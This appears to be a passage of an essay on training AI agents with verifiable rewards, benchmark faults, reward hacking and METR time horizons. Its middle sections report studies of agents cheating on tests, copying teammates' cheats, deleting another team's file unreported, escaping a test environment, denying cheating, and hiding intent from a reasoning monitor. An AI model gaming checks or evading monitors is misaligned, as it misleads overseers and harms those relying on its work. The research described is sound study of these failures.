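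Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise this figure, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data in their own run, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

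They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This was possible because their version of RLVR gives wrong attempts a score of −1 that still counts when the whole group fails, so the model at least moves away from what it has tried. Calling a problem "unsolvable" after 256 failures is slightly too strong, since a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

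The paper's argument is more impressive than its proposed method, which concentrates on the unsolved problems. The method changed pass@256 by at most 0.4 points on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a gain of only three problems, because the benchmark has 30.

Cai and colleagues got a bigger improvement by showing models some solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it the stronger model's solutions, and then continued training with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. They present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but it is equally good evidence for Yue and colleagues' claim that new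 abilities would come from a teacher.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, based on the fact that a long solution requires many steps to go right. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it does so more than one time in three. Nobody has taught it a new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. On this view, the two camps disagree partly about what counts as an ability.

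Work from the rest of 2026 mostly suggests that RLVR depends on what the model can already do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training sharpens existing skills and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of a model's competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the base model already covers the desired solutions. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RLVR changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

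I put most weight on the narrow finding that plain RLVR, in short runs on small models, mainly makes rare successes common. The main experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for the largest version of DeepSeek-V4, so they don't show what much longer training adds at the frontier. A company that wants its billing bugs fixed may not care whether training added a new ability or made a rare success common, since an agent that succeeds on 42% of first attempts instead of 10% is better either way. The difference does matter for Wei's claim that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, because an automatic check can't help a model learn a task it never succeeds at, unless practice on easier tasks or a teacher first gets it to succeed sometimes.

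### Scoring work that has no answer key

The oldest substitute for an answer key is to ask people. Developers show them pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Its prediction then serves as the score. If experts compare the answers, this could work for accountants' reports or medical advice. But Gunjal, Wang and colleagues warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

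Gunjal and colleagues instead use a rubric, a checklist written for one question. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. An "essential" item has a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, or "pitfall", has a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for the report on Brazil might list covering import duties as essential, estimating the exchange-rate risk as important, and inventing sales figures as a pitfall. A report that covers the duties and invents no figures, but omits the exchange-rate risk, scores (1.0 + 0.9) ÷ 2.6 = 0.73. The company could train an agent on such scores. The agent would learn to write more thorough reports, but their advice could still be wrong.

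Rubrics also give partial credit. If none of eight reports is perfect, some will still score higher than others, so the model can learn from the differences. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes training in which an agent makes eight attempts at each task and GPT-5.4 Mini judges each attempt on every rubric item. More serious items carry more weight, certain errors subtract points, and the total can't go below zero. Two rounds of this training used the same pool of just 865 tasks.

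In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, language models wrote most of the rubrics, with 7 to 20 items each. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that physicians wrote rubrics for:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of 10 after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
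| Judge uses a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by humans | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat asking a judge for an overall mark. But much of the benefit depends on having a good answer to start from, since model-written rubrics lost 3.9 points without one. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than a rubric for each question. Preparing the check therefore still takes work, although a model can now do much of it.

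I would discount the HealthBench gains somewhat because GPT-4o mini judged both the practice answers in training and the final answers in the main tests, so a trained model could have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly. The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is more convincing because those questions have an answer key. Training with rubrics improved scores there by up to 7% in relative terms over training with the judge's overall marks.

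In 2026, DeepSeek went a step further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with the model in training, which judges its own answers using rubrics. Training improves both its answers and its judging, and the report says this takes only a small amount of human annotation. Because the agent and the judge are the same model, they are especially likely to share blind spots.

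*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes another approach, which turns an open-ended task into a multiple-choice question so that a program can mark the model's choice. Someone or something must still decide beforehand which option is best, and recognising a good story is a different skill from writing one.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This could be true of random errors. If a checker passes 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct attempt still scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors correct attempts, though less strongly than with a perfect checker. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern, which is how reward hacking starts.

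### Do the gains carry over?

If practice on checkable tasks also improved uncheckable ones, it would matter much less that nobody can score the report on Brazil. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several ways of training the same base model. One run used maths problems with an answer key, and another used ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model without reference answers.

On MATH500, the maths-trained model scored 79.8% and the chat-trained model 79.2%. On HumanEval, a coding test, the two models gained 24.4 and 23.8 points respectively, even though the maths problems included almost no programming. The share of maths problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to about 20% in all the runs, so the models had learned more than how to present their answers properly.

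This result supports the idea that training on one kind of task can improve another, but it counts slightly against verifier's law, because the chat-trained model became about as good at maths without anyone checking its maths. Presumably much of the ability was already in the base model, as Yue and colleagues would expect, and almost any sensible training could bring it out.

Models with nearly the same accuracy on checkable tasks scored very differently on open-ended ones, from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges competing answers to users' requests, and from 29.9 to 61.2 on a similar benchmark. An agent's skill at maths is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its open-ended answers, which depends on how its developers trained it. These benchmarks also measure how much a judge likes an answer, not whether a business plan, for example, would work.

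Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks transfer will be enough, but he isn't quite certain. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked him how soon AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei put the chance of this happening within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt was about disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan. The rest was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He had almost no such doubt about coding.

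Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggests a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise, since people get good at tasks both with and without a check. Amodei replied that models already carry over a lot from tasks with a check to tasks without one. He said GPT-1 did poorly on other kinds of text because it learned mostly from fiction, while GPT-2 generalised because it learned from a broad sample of the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from maths contests to many kinds of work. Even if he is wrong, he expects AI to manage all the verifiable tasks and some of the others.

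The analogy is plausible, but it is not evidence. GPT-2's training text came from the same internet that its users wrote on, while no collection of checkable tasks includes a mission to Mars. Amodei also runs a company whose value depends on whether he is right. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him but adds that models do less well away from the tasks they trained on. It also argues that more work is verifiable than people think, if you count the parts of a task separately. In the report on Brazil, for example, an agent could practise looking up import duties and converting currencies, but someone would still have to judge whether to go.

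### Testing verifier's law

To test verifier's law fairly, researchers would have to rate many tasks for verifiability in advance, spend the same money and computing on each, and see whether AI improved faster on the more verifiable ones. The experiments above only compare kinds of reward on a handful of benchmarks, most of which have answer keys because researchers needed them to score the results.

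The history of AI products can't replace such a test, because labs don't spend the same amount on each task. In an April 2026 talk, according to jc-aiwiki's notes, *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy gave two other possible reasons why models are so good at code and maths. Labs may have chosen to collect data for these subjects, and they may build more training environments where there is money to be made.

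His example of the first is chess. Models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although it had not become any easier to check. The improvement reportedly came from OpenAI's decision to add chess games to the text that GPT-4 learned from.

Karpathy often illustrates how uneven models are outside verifiable domains with a question that is easy to verify. He points out that a model which can rewrite a program of 100,000 lines may tell you to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although you will need the car there. Dubach repeats the example under the heading of verifiability. The question has one sensible answer, and a developer could write a thousand similar questions with an answer key in a few days. If models get it wrong, the likelier reason is that nobody thought of training them on such questions, or that nobody would pay for it, which fits Karpathy's rival explanations better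 than his main one.

Barber and Denain's interviews make the explanations even harder to separate. One founder said that labs look for work that is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and so expected demand for tasks in office software to grow quickly. Maths is at least as checkable as office work and cheaper to write tasks for, yet two interviewees thought demand for it might be shrinking or that it transferred less well to other abilities. If labs cared only about verifiability, they would have little reason to move on from maths.

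Companies can make a task verifiable by spending money on it. Updating a customer record became easy to score because companies paid for a copy of the software and a program to check the result. AI's skill at checkable office work may therefore be a result of how much that work was worth. Rubrics also make it harder to say which tasks are verifiable. If a report counts as verifiable whenever a model can mark it against a checklist, then almost everything is verifiable and the law predicts very little.

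Even so, I don't think the rival explanations work without verifiability. GRPO needs scores that differ within a group, with the better scores going mostly to the better attempts. Demand explains why labs bought copies of Excel before copies of some obscure program, but they could train on either only because a program could score the work.

Checkable work that the big labs have ignored could help show whether verifiability or market size better explains where AI improves. Karpathy tells founders in such niches that they can build their own environments and train a model themselves. If that regularly works where there is little money and no lab interest, verifiability is the main explanation. If these founders mostly fail while the labs' models keep improving at lucrative work that is hard to check, market size would have been the better predictor.

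## When the check is wrong or is gamed

The billing company's test suite can go wrong in three ways. It can reject a good fix because a test still uses last year's tax rate. It can pass a bad fix because nobody wrote a test for customers with two addresses. Or the agent can aim to pass the tests instead of getting the invoices right, which researchers call reward hacking. The first two errors can happen even if the agent isn't gaming the tests. Most of the evidence on these two errors comes from benchmarks, because outsiders can check a benchmark's tests and answer keys one by one.

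### Good work that the check rejects

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code but not the tests, and its fix has to pass every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company chose because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

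In 49 of the 82, the tests accepted only a fix written in a particular way. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that nobody asked for. One report describes a single fault in a maths function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

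The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI checked only problems that had given a model trouble. Even if all 362 are sound, the 82 faulty problems out of 500 limit an agent with no luck or inside knowledge to roughly 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The benchmark had already been cleaned up in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with these faults.

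τ-bench, which gives an agent the job of a customer-service clerk, has also needed auditing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares a 2025 audit of its airline tasks, by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, with a second manual one and with two AI models that looked for answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy or its database. The models' instructions let them report a fault only when the agent had failed the task. An audit like that can find good work that the checker rejected, but it will never find bad work that the checker passed.

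Experts' answer keys can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is easy to compare and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the organisers took these cases back to the physicists, the errors turned out to be in the physicists' own solutions, and the corrected answers matched the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions had left a convention open, so the key had to allow for more than one choice.

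Errors in an answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose that 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, so that it rejects the right answer to those questions. If an agent is right half the time, about 4% of its rejected answers are right. If it is right 99% of the time, about 80% of them are, and its measured score is only about 95%, so nobody using that key could tell that the agent had reached two nines. Developers who train a model on the key also push it away from the correct answers to those questions.

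### Bad work that the check passes

In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, after looking up the booking. The checker mainly compares the final database with what it should contain, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass these tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. Its scores are the same on every run, so it would also appear consistent.

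Reading agents' logs reveals problems that their scores don't show. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes agents that came across a benchmark's answers online, and one that made up numbers when asked to reproduce a study's results. It also describes a grader that recorded an answer when a model tried to decline a question it was unsure about.

A pass can also be misleading when the work is good. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. On one of them, the tests required an option that the task description never asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original fixes. GPT-5.2's fixes worked, but they are poor evidence that it could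 repair the billing company's private code, which it has never seen.

Even an accurate test suite covers only part of what a software team wants. A maintainer, who decides what goes into a project, can reject code that passes every test if it is hard to read or duplicates something that already exists. OpenAI argues that having trained reviewers grade the whole solution, as in GDPval, takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

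### Why training towards a check widens the gap

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed the check, including ones that passed without doing the job. How much this matters depends on how often genuine attempts pass.

Take a simple form of training in which the model learns to imitate its own accepted attempts. Suppose that at the start it makes an honest attempt 99% of the time, and that 20% of honest attempts succeed. In the other 1% it games the check, which always works. In each round, the share of attempts that game the check becomes whatever share of the accepted attempts they made up in the round before:

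| Rounds of training | Attempts that game the check | Attempts that pass | Attempts that do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 0.6% |

The score rises in every round while the real success rate falls. A developer who looked only at the score would see a modest improvement after the first round and continue.

If honest attempts passed 95% of the time instead of 20%, gaming would have almost no advantage and would rise only from 1% to 1.3% in five rounds. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves only once in 64 attempts, and at that rate a reliable way of gaming the check has a 64-fold advantage in each round. A faulty test that rejects every honest fix is even worse, because only gaming attempts remain after the first round.

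The example is exaggerated because it assumes that the model never gets better at honest fixes, and models usually do. The developers might also notice the gaming and repair the check, but they would have to look at the attempts themselves, because the gaming doesn't show in the score.

### The agent-swarm study

A model can also start gaming a check without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Every agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it.

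Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These results come from several of them:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
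| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (and nearly always rejected it) | 34% |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on automatic checks, because nobody had cheated yet and the added sentence only described how an ordinary test suite works.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

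Other models reacted differently to one accepted cheat in the shared record. With gpt-4.1, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started higher, at 17%, but reached only 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's setup makes cheating look more common than it would be at a company with sound tests, because honest work could never pass. But SWE-bench Verified had at least 82 problems on which correct code was likely to fail, and most companies' test suites have had less scrutiny. A check that wrongly rejects good work gives an agent a reason to game it, so repairing such tests should also reduce reward hacking. Vaid has some evidence for this. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell by about half for two models, to 44% for gpt-4.1 and 32% for gpt-5.6-terra. But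 gpt-5.6-luna still cheated 81% of the time, down from 95%.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI-security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

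The last column of this table gives the highest reliability an agent could have if every cheat got past the company's checks and counted as a failure:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Most nines possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 1.1 |
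| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 0.9 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% | 0.8 to 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 0.2 |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, so a slightly different choice of scenarios could easily double that score or bring it to zero. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

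The low rates also don't hold in every setting. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and in none of Vaid's. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, which is the reverse of what Vaid found.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the logs may have missed some cases.

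Cheating also happens outside tests designed to detect it. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to game the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The evidence on reward hacking in everyday use is little more than anecdote. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many jobs went without trouble, so the complaints can't be turned into a rate. They also leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

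### Which remedies work

Forbidding cheating isn't enough to prevent it, since every agent in Vaid's experiments was told not to cheat and some still did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants detectable opportunities to cheat in coding tasks, so a program can count how many agents take them. It also tests whether a warning in the prompt reduces kinds of cheating that the warning doesn't mention, which are the harder problem for a company that can't list every kind.

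Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, meaning tests the agent hasn't seen. None of the 17 experiments measured how well this works. Hidden tests can depend on details the agent has no fair way to learn, such as the requirement in SWE-bench Verified that a function be named `get_annotation`, so the more a company hides, the more completely it has to describe the job. Tests also stop being hidden once they get into a model's training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

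In one of Vaid's experiments, a second kind of check caught almost all the cheating that the tests had missed. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, all of which had passed the tests. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so it could recognise cheating that it might well have committed itself. This somewhat eases the worry about shared blind spots, but a cheat that breaks an explicit rule is probably easier to spot than an honest mistake in the tax calculation.

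But the rejected cheats stayed in the team's shared record, and of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 cheated anyway. Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective when they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

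Training a model against a monitor can backfire. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor caught reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training score and trained the model heavily, it kept cheating but stopped stating its intent to cheat in its reasoning. The model had learned to game the monitor too, as we would expect from the table of training rounds for any check with a gap.

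Human spot checks are better at identifying a bad agent than at stopping bad work. Suppose the billing company has someone review 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and the reviewer recognises every cheat. If the agent cheats in 4.1% of jobs, the reviewer has an 88% chance of finding at least one cheat. If it cheats in 0.8%, the chance is only 33%. Either way, the other 950 jobs go out unreviewed. An audit can still change what other agents do later, but in Vaid's experiment 68% of agents copied a cheat even after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the agent responsible.

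### Is a checkable task still an automatable one?

Gaming hardly matters for some checkable tasks. In AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem, the score is the size of the hexagon, so a better valid score is what the mathematicians want. Most checks on office work or software test only some of what people want, so an agent can pass them without doing the job.

We can use the delegation rule to estimate how much cheating could cost. A developer charged $200 for a job, while the agent and the check together cost $25. The estimate assumes that every cheat passes the check and causes the full loss, and it leaves out honest mistakes. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of jobs costs an average of $41 per job if each bad job loses $2,000, and $185 if it loses $20,000. If the agent cheats in 4.1% of jobs, the averages are $107 and $845. At 62.8%, delegating costs an average of $1,281 per job even with the smaller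 loss.

The best models game checks rarely enough that, where mistakes are fairly cheap, a company can hand work over to them, tolerate some gaming and still save money. It couldn't have done so with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even with the same tasks and tests. To decide whether to delegate, a company therefore needs to know both how verifiable the work is and how the agent behaves when passing the check is easier than doing the job.

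If a bad job costs $20,000, a cheating rate of 0.8% uses up almost all of the savings, even if the agent makes no honest mistakes. Companies with such work need either a check that also catches gaming, as Vaid's AI reviewer did, or an agent that games its checks much less often. Cheating rates can fall quickly, as when the rate dropped from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. But an agent can't reach three nines on a job if it cheats undetected in more than one run in a thousand, and 25 scenarios are too few to show that any model cheats that rarely.

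## How errors add up over a long task

Suppose the billing company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The job takes 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish the job correctly only about 37% of the time.

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ:

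| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 99% of 100-step jobs correctly, an agent must succeed at each step with probability 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99% (four nines). When failures are rare, ten times as many steps means about ten times as many failed jobs. So an agent with four nines on a single step has three nines on a ten-step job and two on a hundred-step job.

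One hard step can cause most of a job's failures. If 99 steps of a 100-step job each succeed 99.99% of the time and the last one, say merging duplicate customers, succeeds 60% of the time, the whole job succeeds 59% of the time. Making the other 99 steps perfect would raise that to only 60%.

The rule applies only where one failure spoils the whole task. If an agent sends out 100 separate invoices, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, but on average only one customer gets a wrong bill.

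### The half-life model

It is hard to say how many steps a real job has, because reading a file could count as one step or ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a skilled human would need for it, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then halves with every fixed stretch of task length, just as a radioactive sample halves with every fixed stretch of time. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

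S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate is its time horizon, so the half-life is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t, which gives t = h × ln p / ln 0.5. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

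| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 91 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds |

Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If the half-life model is right, a company that needs three nines and doesn't check the results can only give this agent tasks that would take a human less than a minute.

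### How METR estimates time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the 50% time horizon to express what an AI can do in units people understand. In the post announcing the paper, METR wrote that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

METR measures the length of most of its tasks by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them, then averaging the successful times (using the geometric mean). An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's success rates, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

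METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The people METR times start without any background, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours but might take someone who already knew the code much less. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them all. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to split up.

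The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a simple test of the half-life model. Ord reports both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, does so for GPT-5. For 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's report on the models of February and March:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1/4 |
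| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 1/5 |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours | 1/8 |
| AI companies' best internal models, early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours | 1/4 or less |
| Half-life model | | | about 1/3 |

Horizons have grown since then. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 20, 2026 update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, according to the same report. Faisal gives no success rate, but METR's headline figures are for a 50% success rate.

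These long horizons are rough estimates. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those take people. By January 2026, the latest models already failed relatively few tasks in the set (METR, 2026), and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks, but they still wrote in its title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

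Reward hacking also inflates some of the scores. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs to be illegitimate. METR looks for such runs and rescores them before it publishes a horizon, but it could miss some.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the growth rate is better established than any one model's horizon.

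### Does a constant failure rate fit the data?

The 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate implies. One pair of figures is weak evidence for this because the estimates are so uncertain. For the best public models of early 2026, the interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours, and if the true figure were 5 hours, the half-life model would give an 80% horizon of 1 hour 37 minutes, close to METR's estimate. But the 80% horizon is shorter than the half-life model predicts in every measured pair. Metavert estimates that the 50% horizon is four to ten times the 80% horizon across recent models, compared with about three times in the half-life model.

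A failure rate that falls as the task goes on would explain this. The agent would make most of its fatal mistakes early, which shortens the 80% horizon, but an agent that got past the start would have a good chance of finishing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton fitted curves of this kind to the data and found that failure rates fell for leading models and fell even more steeply for humans. Ord accepted this in 2026 and stopped assuming a constant failure rate.

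But the same pattern also appears if every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. If an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 80 minutes, less than a quarter as long. Nearly all its failures on short tasks come from the hard half. As tasks get longer, the agent fails most of the hard ones, so most of its successes come from the easy half.

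Failures cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, all six attempts at a task would have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. A company that finds out which of its jobs the agent does reliably can safely delegate those, even though the agent's average success rate across all the jobs is close to 50%.

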